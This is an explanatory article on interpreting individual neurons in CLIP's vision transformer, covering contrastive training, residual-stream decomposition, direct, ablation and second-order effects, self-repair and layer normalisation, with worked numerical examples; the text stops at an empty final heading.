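# Reading what individual neurons in CLIP contribute to its image embedding

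## How CLIP builds an image embedding, and where neurons come in

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021 for relating pictures to text. Each model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is called a vector, or embedding, and training brings the two vectors close together when the caption belongs to the picture. *Clipstral* (2026), an image, video and text model from the company Mistral, still uses this two-encoder design and the same training loss.

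Because CLIP places images and captions in the same space, researchers can study a part of the image encoder by comparing what it adds to the final vector with the vectors of words and phrases. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) does this for single neurons, of which the encoder has tens of thousands.

### Training on pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both encoders on them from scratch. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a text, and only $N$ of these are real. The encoders learn to give the real pairings a high similarity and the other $N^2 - N$ a low one, which is why the training is called contrastive.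 The team first tried predicting the words of each caption, but found that learning to pick out the right caption was much more efficient.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image $I$ and a text $t$, with encoders $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

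The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. The image and text vectors both lie in the same space, called the joint embedding space.

### Classifying without further training

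A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into classes it wasn't trained to sort, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the model picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's.

Suppose the space had three dimensions and a picture had the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The caption "A photo of a dog" has (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "A photo of a ship" has (0, 0.6, 0.8), all invented numbers. Each vector has length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product, which is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the dog and 0.36 for the ship. The dog caption scores higher, so CLIP classifies the picture as a dog. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a factor learned in training, exponentiates the results and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials. With a factor of 10, the dog would get 99.8 per cent.

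Now suppose a component inside the image encoder adds (0, 0.3, 0.4), half the ship caption's vector, to the picture's vector. The sum is (0.8, 0.9, 0.4), and its cosines are 0.95 with the dog caption and 0.68 with the ship caption. The answer is still "dog", but the cosine with the ship caption is much higher than before, and we can describe the component's addition as "some ship". Real additions are seldom this tidy, but the principle holds in hundreds of dimensions because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products.

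On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 per cent accuracy this way, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. Using the photo template instead of the class name alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, partly because a single word can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the crane that is a machine and the crane that is a bird, and the text encoder cannot distinguish them from the word alone. Single-word descriptions of directions in this space have the same problem.

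### From pixels to one vector

CLIP's image encoders are either ResNets, which are convolutional networks, or vision transformers. The vision transformers follow the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Gandelsman and colleagues mostly study ViT-B-32, where B stands for the "base" size and 32 for the width of a patch in pixels.

The encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Each patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder adds a second vector, also learned, to mark the patch's place in the grid. It then joins a class token, whose starting value is the same for every picture, to the 49 patch tokens. The encoder keeps only the class token at the end, so all the information about the picture in CLIP's output must pass from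 the patch tokens to the class token.

The 50 tokens then pass through 12 layers. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites its input. Each one computes something and adds it to what was already there:

$$\hat z^{\,l} = z^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(z^{\,l-1}), \qquad z^{\,l} = \hat z^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat z^{\,l})$$

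*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream carries information between layers and does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds to it stays there for every later layer to read unless one of them cancels it.

After the last layer, a matrix $P$ projects the class token from 768 numbers down to 512, and the result is the image embedding. The class token is a running total and $P$ is linear, so the embedding splits into a sum, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write out:

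$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,z^{0}_{\text{class}} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} P\,\big[\mathrm{Attn}^l\big]_{\text{class}} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} P\,\big[\mathrm{MLP}^l\big]_{\text{class}}$$

The 25 terms are the starting value and the contributions of 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks. Each term is a vector in the joint embedding space, so it can be compared with text. Later terms depend on earlier ones, because what a block writes to the stream also changes what later blocks compute.

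The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales a token before each block and, in many versions of CLIP, again before the final projection. The scale depends on the token's whole vector, and therefore on the image. For a given image, though, layer normalisation only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so the embedding is still a sum once its terms include these corrections. Gandelsman and colleagues make the corrections in all their experiments.

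### The two jobs of an attention head

An attention block in ViT-B-32 has 12 heads, which work in parallel and independently add their results to the residual stream. Each head computes which tokens to read from and what information to copy from them.

An attention head uses queries and keys to set how much information it takes from each token. It computes a query vector from the token that will receive information and a key vector from every token that could supply it. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, rescales these scores and turns them into positive attention weights that sum to 1. For the class token, a head might put most of the weight on three patches that show a dog's face and almost none on the sky. The weights change from picture to picture.

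For the second job the head has a fixed linear map. It compresses each token's vector from 768 numbers to 64 and then expands the result to 768 again. Multiplied together, the two steps make one 768-by-768 matrix, the value-output matrix $W_{VO}$. Since everything has to pass through 64 numbers, a head can transmit at most 64 independent directions out of 768 and loses the others. What the attention block of layer $l$ adds to the class token is then

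$$\big[\mathrm{Attn}^l\big]_{\text{class}} = \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{i=0}^{49} a_i^{l,h}(I)\; W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is token $i$, where token 0 is the class token, and $a_i^{l,h}(I)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives token $i$ for image $I$.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are completely separable, which makes neurons easier to study. For any fixed vector in a patch token, the image determines how strongly a head passes it to the class token, but the direction in which it arrives depends only on $W_{VO}$, which is fixed after training. Layer normalisation complicates this slightly.

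### Neurons

The MLP block is where the neurons are. It multiplies a token's vector by one matrix to get 3,072 numbers, puts each of them through a curve called GELU, which leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix to get back to 768. A neuron is one of the 3,072 units in the middle, and its activation is its value after the GELU. To each neuron belongs one column of the second matrix, its output weights. Write $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ at token $i$ and $w^{l,n}$ for the output weights. The neuron then adds to the residual stream at that token

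$$p_i^{l,n}(I)\; w^{l,n}$$

So a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, and the image affects only the multiple. The neuron has a separate activation at each of the 50 tokens, which are the class token and 49 patches. What it adds at a patch can affect the embedding only if a later attention head carries it to the class token. No attention head follows the neurons in the last layer, so what they add at the patches doesn't affect the embedding.

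The table gives the sizes of ViT-B-32 and the larger ViT-L-14, which researchers often use to repeat their experiments. Radford and colleagues list the input size, layers, width, heads and embedding dimension. The number of neurons per layer comes from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, whose architecture CLIP follows closely. The token counts and totals are calculated by arithmetic.

| | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
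|---|---|---|
| Input, in pixels | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |
| Tokens (patches + class token) | 49 + 1 = 50 | 256 + 1 = 257 |
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Neurons in total | 36,864 | 98,304 |
| Dimension of the embedding | 512 | 768 |

The residual stream of ViT-B-32 has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in it can be mutually perpendicular. A single layer has four times that many neurons, so their output weight vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

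Individual neurons often mix concepts as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls a neuron polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. For CLIP, it helps to use the word a little more broadly, for a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts or pushes the embedding toward them. For example, neuron 2914 in ViT-B-32, in the layer that Gandelsman and colleagues call layer 9, pushes the embedding toward both "yacht" and "cabriolet". A single label such as "expensive leisure vehicles" could perhaps cover both, and whether two concepts are unrelated is often a matter of judgement.

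### Mean ablation

To learn how much a component matters, researchers remove it and see what gets worse. One way to remove it is to set its output to zero, but the component may never output zero in normal use, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Mean ablation instead replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset.

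If a neuron's activation is 0.2 on nearly every picture and 4 on pictures of snow, with an average of 0.3, mean ablation sets it to 0.3 everywhere. This removes the signal for snow and leaves the steady background about where it was. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the general rule that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the dataset and preserves what is constant. A component that adds the same vector to every embedding will therefore look unimportant under mean ablation, however long the vector is. That is reasonable, since a constant addition cannot help tell one picture from another. The result also depends on the dataset used to compute the average.

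The technique works on any quantity inside the network, including whole attention heads. Gandelsman and colleagues tried it in 2023 on Waterbirds, a test set that pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to classify the birds by their background. The researchers chose the heads whose descriptions concerned places and replaced those heads' contributions to the embedding with averages. In ViT-L-14, accuracy on the combination of bird and background that CLIP classified worst rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent.

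### The question for a single neuron

Researchers first labelled CLIP's neurons by the images that activate them most. Using this method, Goh, Olah and colleagues (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021) found a neuron in a ResNet version of CLIP that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. They found no neuron for San Francisco, although OpenAI reported in its summary of the study that CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken there.

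Labels of that kind describe what activates a neuron, which may differ from what the neuron does to the output. The question here is what one of the 36,864 neurons adds to the 512 numbers of the image embedding, and whether that addition can be described in words. The neuron's output weights aren't enough to answer this. They are a vector of 768 numbers in the residual stream, where there are no captions to compare them with, and most of what the neuron writes goes to patch tokens that the encoder later discards. The rest has to pass through later layers, which it can do by many routes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt propose measuring the second-order effect, which is the neuron's contribution through routes that pass through exactly one later attention head.

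## Choosing which effect of a neuron to measure

Researchers already had two standard measures of what a part of a network contributes. One is the direct effect, which is what the part writes directly to the output. The other is the ablation effect, which is how much the output changes when they replace the part's activation and rerun the network. For neurons in CLIP, these two measures and the second-order effect can differ widely.

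*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple case that carries over to CLIP, illustrated here with invented numbers. The score for a photograph of a ski slope is the dot product of its embedding with the vector for "snow". Neuron A is active on the snowy patches, and later attention heads carry its output from there to the class token, adding 1.0 to the score. Neuron B, one layer after A, reads A's output and writes the opposite, which lowers the score by 0.7 when it reaches the class token. Everything else adds 0.5, so the score is 0.8. A is inactive at the class token, and its average activation over many pictures is close to zero.

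| Measure | How to obtain it | Can later layers react? | Neuron A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Read off what A writes at the class token | No | 0 |
| Second-order effect | Add up what single later heads carry from A to the class token | No | 1.0 |
| Ablation effect | Set A to its average, rerun the network and compare the scores | Yes | 0.3 |

Ablating A lowers the score only from 0.8 to 0.5, an ablation effect of 0.3, because B no longer counteracts A once A is inactive.

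Gandelsman and colleagues call the ablation effect the "indirect effect", but that term has a narrower meaning in causal analysis. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definitions for transformers. The total effect is the change in the output when researchers replace a component's value and let everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change when everything downstream keeps its old value, and the indirect effect covers every route except the direct one. By these definitions, replacing a neuron's activation and rerunning CLIP gives the total effect. The difference between the total and indirect effects matters little here, because the direct effect hardly varies between images. But the second-order effect is only part of the indirect effect. It leaves out routes through later neurons, routes through several heads in a row, and any influence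 on where the heads attend.

### What neurons write straight to the output

In the sum that makes up CLIP's image embedding, the term for each MLP block is itself a sum over the block's neurons. The term that belongs to neuron $n$ of layer $l$ is its direct effect:

$$P\,p_0^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$$

A neuron's direct effect is what it adds at the class token, projected into the joint embedding space. It doesn't include the neuron's activations at the patches. Direct effects take little compute, since one ordinary run of the model gives all of them.

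The method comes from work on language models. McGrath and colleagues trace it to the "logit lens", which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for GPT-2 in 2020. A logit is the score a language model gives to a possible next word. The logit lens applies the model's last step to an intermediate state to see which words already score highest at that point. McGrath and colleagues show that applying it to a single layer's output gives essentially the layer's direct effect, provided the normalisation factor stays at its value from the ordinary run.

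In 2023 Gandelsman and colleagues measured how much CLIP's accuracy depends on the direct effects of its MLP blocks. They used three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-text pairs. In each model they replaced the direct effects of all MLP blocks at once with their averages over the ImageNet validation set. They also averaged the part of the attention heads' output that comes from the class token, leaving only the part that comes from the patches unchanged. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

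| Model | Intact | MLP terms averaged | Class-token reads averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Removing the MLP terms lowered accuracy by between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points. The last four attention layers matter far more. Averaging away all the earlier attention layers made little difference, but averaging away the last four as well cut accuracy drastically. In ViT-L-14, those four layers contain 64 heads. The model still reached 72.77 per cent accuracy with each of these heads confined to 60 directions, each labelled with a text, and every other term averaged away.

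So most of what distinguishes one embedding from another comes through late attention heads that attend to the patches. The neurons ran normally during these tests and the late heads still received their output, so the small losses in the table show only that neurons contribute little by the direct route. The losses were also measured on ImageNet, and other tasks may depend more on the MLP terms.

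### Why the direct effect still suits attention heads

Late heads write straight into the class token, so their direct effect captures much of what they do. Researchers still use the 2023 decomposition to measure this effect. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) applied it to ViT-L-14, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The model classified 78.2 per cent of the female doctors as nurses, against 39.4 per cent of the male doctors. The team compared what each head adds to the embedding with the vectors of words for genders, ages and occupations, and picked out four late heads that seemed to carry information about gender.

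Replacing the output of these four heads with its average reduced the link between gender and predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). Accuracy rose by 0.42 per cent. Random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. However, Yasser and colleagues chose their selection thresholds by searching, on the same data, for the values that gave the least bias without a loss of accuracy. They did not choose the random heads this way, so some of the improvement may come from the search. For age, removing the candidate heads had weaker and less consistent effects, which could mean that the model spreads information about age over more components.

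CLIP is open to typographic attacks, in which a written word overrides what the picture shows. For example, it classifies a photograph of a cat with "Goose" written across it as a goose. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also treats the residual stream as a sum. Liu and colleagues split each attention head's output into simpler features and find the heads whose features depend on written text. While the model runs, they shift those heads' attention from the patches to the class token. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1 per cent.

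Yasser and colleagues edit terms in the finished sum, so the other components' outputs stay the same. Liu and colleagues change the heads inside the running network, where later layers could have undone the change. The accuracy gains show that later layers mostly did not, so Liu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about the effect of switching the heads off.

### Ablation and self-repair

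For neurons, the obvious alternative to the direct effect is to intervene in the same way. Gandelsman and colleagues replace the neuron's activation at each token with its average for that token position, $\bar p_i^{\,l,n}$, and rerun the layers that follow. The ablation effect is the difference between the two embeddings:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)\;-\;M_{\text{image}}\big(I \,\big|\, p_i^{l,n} \leftarrow \bar p_i^{\,l,n}\ \text{for every token } i\big)$$

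A neuron's total effect includes every route from the neuron to the output, so researchers can measure it without assuming which routes matter. The main objection is self-repair, which means that when researchers ablate one component, later components often change in a way that partly compensates for the loss.

The first known case of this compensation came from GPT-2 Small, a language model, on a task where it completes a sentence with the right name. Three attention heads copy the name to the output. When researchers ablate them, later heads change their contributions in ways that compensate for the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the compensation to two heads that normally suppress the name and do so less once the copying heads are ablated.

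McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain player plays, and ablated one layer at a time. Before and after each ablation, they measured every other layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased attention layer 20's direct effect in favour of the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers normally have a negative direct effect on the preferred answer, and this effect weakened after an ablation. In the middle layers, where both changes were strongest, together they offset about 70 per cent of the drop caused by the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that disables random units and so encourages redundancy, so dropout does not explain these results.

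Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads, several families of language models and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found that the amount of self-repair varies greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeds the head's own contribution, so that ablating a helpful head improves the prediction. By their rough estimate, about 30 per cent of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a component tends to shorten the vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. This mechanism probably matters less for CLIP's accuracy, because rescaling an embedding does not change its cosine with any caption. Another part of the repair comes from a few neurons that behave like neuron B on the ski slope.

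Gandelsman and colleagues' second objection to ablating single neurons is that neurons can be redundant. If many neurons carry the same concept, removing one changes little even if no other component reacts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) provides evidence on this from image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information between tokens in a different way. Ablating a single block lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on model size. Ablating all blocks of one type together lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single losses. MambaVision isn't CLIP, and a block is much larger than a neuron, but the result shows that single ablations can greatly understate a group's effect in a vision model.

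### Do later components react, or were they already pushing back?

Researchers disagree about what happens in self-repair. In one account, a backup component is dormant until the main component fails. In the other, a component counteracts the main one all along, and ablating the main one removes the signal that triggers this.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) takes the first view. A fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the model is intact, so the method first ablates the main components and then looks for components whose removal does more harm than before. On the name task in GPT-2, freezing the heads found this way sharply worsened performance once the main heads were ablated.

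Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation seen after an ablation comes from components that were already opposing the signal, not from backups that switch on. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then turned down the signal in these neurons in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should stay flat up to some point and then rise, whereas a component that was already opposing the signal should change in proportion to it. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 68 changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. These proportions may not hold for other components, because they studied only one task and selected directions whose output weights relate to words for truth and falsehood.

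*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found, without ablating anything, that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to write partly against what the previous layer has just written, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If CLIP did the same, the next layer might cancel much of what a neuron writes. However, the paper cites earlier work on vision transformers that found positive cosines between layers, so their layers tend to reinforce one another. Those cosines are averages over whole layers, and individual neurons could still oppose each other.

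The meaning of a second-order effect depends on which view is right. If B opposes A even before A is ablated, CLIP's embedding of the ski slope never contained the full 1.0 of snow measured by A's second-order effect. If B is a dormant backup, the embedding did contain the full amount, and ablation understates it.

### The comparison on layer 9

Gandelsman and colleagues compared the two measures on layer 9 of ViT-B-32. First they ablated all 3,072 neurons in the layer and reran the rest of the network. Then, without changing the run, they replaced the neurons' second-order effects in the final embedding with their averages. To check how simple each kind of effect is, they also calculated how much of the variation in a neuron's effects across many images lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

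| | Ablation effect | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy after removal | 52.3% | 29.6% |
| Variation along one direction | 11.0% | 48.2% |

"Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP" concludes that self-repair masks what the neurons do when they are ablated, and that the second-order effect reveals what they do and is easier to describe. The paper's numbers support part of this conclusion.

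The two removals are different operations. Write $\phi_n(I)$ for the second-order effect of neuron $n$ on image $I$ and $\bar\phi_n$ for its average. Removing the second-order effects turns the embedding into

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)-\sum_{n}\big(\phi_n(I)-\bar\phi_n\big)$$

This subtracts a contribution from a finished sum. The later layers have already processed the intact input, so they can neither compensate for the loss nor be disrupted by it. Both can happen when the network is rerun. If the loss only disrupted the later layers, accuracy after the rerun would probably be below the 29.6 per cent measured after subtraction. It is 22.7 points higher, which suggests that on balance the later layers compensate for much of the loss.

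But the gap between subtracting A and rerunning the network without it doesn't show how other neurons compensate. On the ski slope, A adds 1.0, B opposes it with −0.7, and everything else adds 0.5, for a score of 0.8. Subtracting A's 1.0 leaves −0.2, because B's −0.7 is still in the sum. Rerunning the network without A gives 0.5, because B then adds nothing. Now suppose that B is a dormant backup, which adds nothing in the ordinary run and 0.7 when A is inactive, and that everything else adds −0.2. These values give the same three scores, so the comparison can't distinguish the two cases. If B was opposing A, part of the drop from subtraction is an artefact of removing A's contribution while keeping B's response to it.

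McGrath and colleagues' procedure could settle this question for CLIP. One would record what each later head and neuron contributes before and after ablating layer 9, and check which contributions were already negative in the intact run. Gandelsman and colleagues report only the final accuracies. Their comparison also gives little evidence about redundancy within the layer, because both removals take out all 3,072 neurons at once.

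Accuracy is also hard to interpret as a measure because an ablation can lower it by moving a vector a long way, whatever information is removed. Kousar and Zia tested for this by shuffling the entries of the change that an ablation makes, which keeps the change's size but destroys its content. In MambaVision, the shuffled changes did almost as much damage as the real ones. In DeiT-Small, which is closer to CLIP's encoder because it is a plain vision transformer, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than shuffled ones, so content did matter there. Layer 9 has no such control, so it is unclear how much of the 22.7-point gap reflects a larger shift of the embedding.

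The second-order effect is simpler than the ablation effect partly because of how it is defined. Only two layers with 12 heads each follow layer 9 (the numbering starts at 0), and each head passes on a neuron's output weights in a direction that is fixed apart from normalisation. A second-order effect is therefore a mixture of at most about 24 fixed vectors in a space of 512 dimensions. The ablation effect also passes through the later neurons and can point in any direction. The second-order effect's simplicity makes it easier to describe, but isn't evidence that it is closer to what the neuron does. Even for the second-order effect, a single direction accounts for slightly less than half of the variation.

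The comparison covers one layer of one model. Removing a layer's second-order effects did less damage in ViT-L-14 than in ViT-B-32, and the damage was spread over more layers.

### Which measure fits which question

Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair makes the "true effect" of a component unclear. A component may contribute a lot to the output but still be fully replaceable. Whether such a component is important depends on what one wants to know.

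The second-order effect measures how much of an image's embedding, as CLIP computed it, came from a given neuron through a single later head. It is useful for describing neurons in words because it covers the image patches, which the direct effect misses, and lies in the same space as the captions. Later layers also cannot mask it by reacting to the neuron. However, it describes only one part of the sum that forms the embedding, and other parts may cancel it.

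The ablation effect measures how the embedding would differ if the neuron had stayed at its average. Anyone who wants to delete a neuron or predict what an edit will do needs this measure, including the compensation that makes it hard to interpret. For example, an engineer who switched off neuron A to make CLIP rely less on snow would expect the score to fall by 1.0, based on the neuron's second-order effect, but it would fall by only 0.3. Gradient and Jacobian methods, which estimate how the output responds to small changes, are related to the ablation effect. The measured effect can also depend on the replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues found that setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes different amounts of signal on different inputs, and can even reverse the signal.

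## Computing a neuron's second-order effect, step by step

One ordinary run of CLIP on an image gives the quantities in a second-order effect that depend on the image, and the trained weights give the rest, so the computation needs no intervention or additional training. It traces the output of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ through one later attention head to the image embedding, then sums the results over all tokens and later heads.

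### From the neuron to the embedding

The neuron adds its output at token $i$, $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$, to the running total $z_i$. Attention runs before the MLP block within each layer, so the first attention block that can take this output as input is in layer $l+1$.

Leave layer normalisation aside for now. Head $h$ of a later layer $l'$ multiplies each token by its value-output matrix and by an attention weight, and adds the results to the class token. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. So if $r_i$ stands for everything in $z_i$ except the neuron's vector,

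$$a_i^{l',h}(I)\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,z_i \;=\; a_i^{l',h}(I)\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n} \;+\; a_i^{l',h}(I)\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,r_i$$

The first term on the right is the contribution the head carries from the neuron at token $i$. The calculation uses the attention weight the model computed on this image and ignores any influence the neuron had on that weight.

At the end of the network, the matrix $P$ projects what the head added to the class token into the joint embedding space. Adding up these projections gives the second-order effect as Gandelsman and colleagues define it:

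$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_{h,\,i}\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\;P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

Here $l'$ runs over the layers after the neuron's own, $h$ over the heads in each layer, and $i$ over the tokens, from the class token ($i = 0$) to the last patch ($i = K$). The sum includes the class token because later heads can attend to it as well as to the patches. It excludes the neuron's direct effect, which doesn't pass through any head.

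### One number and one vector per head

The activation and the attention weight are single numbers, so the formula can collect them in front. For each later head, define

$$s_n^{l',h}(I)=\sum_{i=0}^{K}p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I),\qquad v_n^{l',h}=P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

The effect is then the sum of $s_n^{l',h}(I)\,v_n^{l',h}$ over the later heads. The number $s$ is the neuron's attention-weighted activation, so it is large when the neuron is active at tokens the head attends to and zero when the neuron is active only at tokens the head ignores. The vector $v$ depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every image and needs to be computed only once.

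A neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B-32 has 24 heads after it, so 24 such numbers determine its second-order effect on any image. A neuron in layer 0 has 132 heads after it. A neuron in layer 11 has none, so its second-order effect is always zero. The whole encoder has about 2.4 million pairs of a neuron and a later head.

CLIP's stored weights don't include a separate value-output matrix for each head. The standard implementation concatenates the 12 heads' outputs, of 64 numbers each, and multiplies all 768 numbers by one output matrix. *From Weights to Concepts*, which analyzes CLIP's attention weights without using images, gives the equivalent form for single heads. It splits the output matrix into 12 blocks of 64 rows, one per head, and multiplies each head's value matrix by its block. Computing $v$ takes less computation without building the full 768-by-768 matrix. The neuron's output weights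 can be multiplied by the value matrix to give 64 numbers, then by the head's block to give 768, and then by $P$ to give 512.

### A worked example

Suppose the joint embedding space has two dimensions, the image has a class token and two patches, and only two heads, A and B, follow the neuron. The neuron's activations on the three tokens are 0, 2 and 0.5.

| Token | Activation | Weight in A | Weight in B | Product for A | Product for B |
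|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Patch 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.4 |

The weighted activations are 1.45 for head A and 0.4 for head B. Let the fixed vectors be (1, 0.2) for A and (0.1, 1) for B. The second-order effect is

$$1.45\,(1,\,0.2)+0.4\,(0.1,\,1)=(1.45,\,0.29)+(0.04,\,0.40)=(1.49,\,0.69)$$

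If the caption "snow" has the vector (1, 0) and "sled" has (0, 1), the neuron adds 1.49 to the embedding's dot product with "snow" and 0.69 to its dot product with "sled". The neuron's direct effect is zero because it is inactive at the class token.

Summing over heads first gives each patch's contribution. Patch 1 contributes (1.42, 0.48) and patch 2 contributes (0.07, 0.21), so nearly all of the "snow" comes from patch 1.

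Doubling the activations doubles the effect without changing its direction, but attention can change the direction. If the two heads swapped their attention weights, the weighted activations would be 0.4 for A and 1.45 for B, and the effect would be (0.545, 1.53). The same activations would add more "sled" than "snow". Determining how closely a real neuron keeps to one direction therefore requires measurement.

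### Why layer normalisation gets in the way

Layer normalisation comes before each attention block and again before the final projection. For a vector $x$ of 768 numbers, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma * \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant included to prevent division by zero. The gains $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$ are learned vectors, and the star denotes entrywise multiplication.

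Normalising two vectors separately and then adding them can give a different result from normalising their sum. With gains of 1 and offsets of 0, normalising (1, −1) leaves it unchanged, because its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Normalising (3, −3) also gives (1, −1), so the normalised vectors add up to (2, −2). But the original vectors add up to (4, −4), which normalises to (1, −1).

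Layer normalisation can't be split exactly among the parts of its input because it divides by the standard deviation, which depends on all the parts at once. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) rewrites layer normalisation as a fixed matrix applied to $x$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$, plus an offset $\beta$. In that form, the division is the only step that isn't linear, apart from adding the offset. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) calls its split of a token into content and position approximate because both parts share one standard deviation.

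The remedy is to freeze the scale, which means running the model on the image, recording $\sigma$ for every token at every normalisation, and treating the recorded values as constants. In the small example, the sum (4, −4) has a standard deviation of 4. Dividing each part by 4 gives (0.25, −0.25) and (0.75, −0.75), which add up to the normalised sum, (1, −1).

This split is exact for the image used to measure the scale. It divides credit for the output between the parts, but does not predict what would happen without one of them. If (3, −3) were absent, the scale would be 1 and the remaining part would be (1, −1) after scaling, four times its share.

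### The formula with frozen scales

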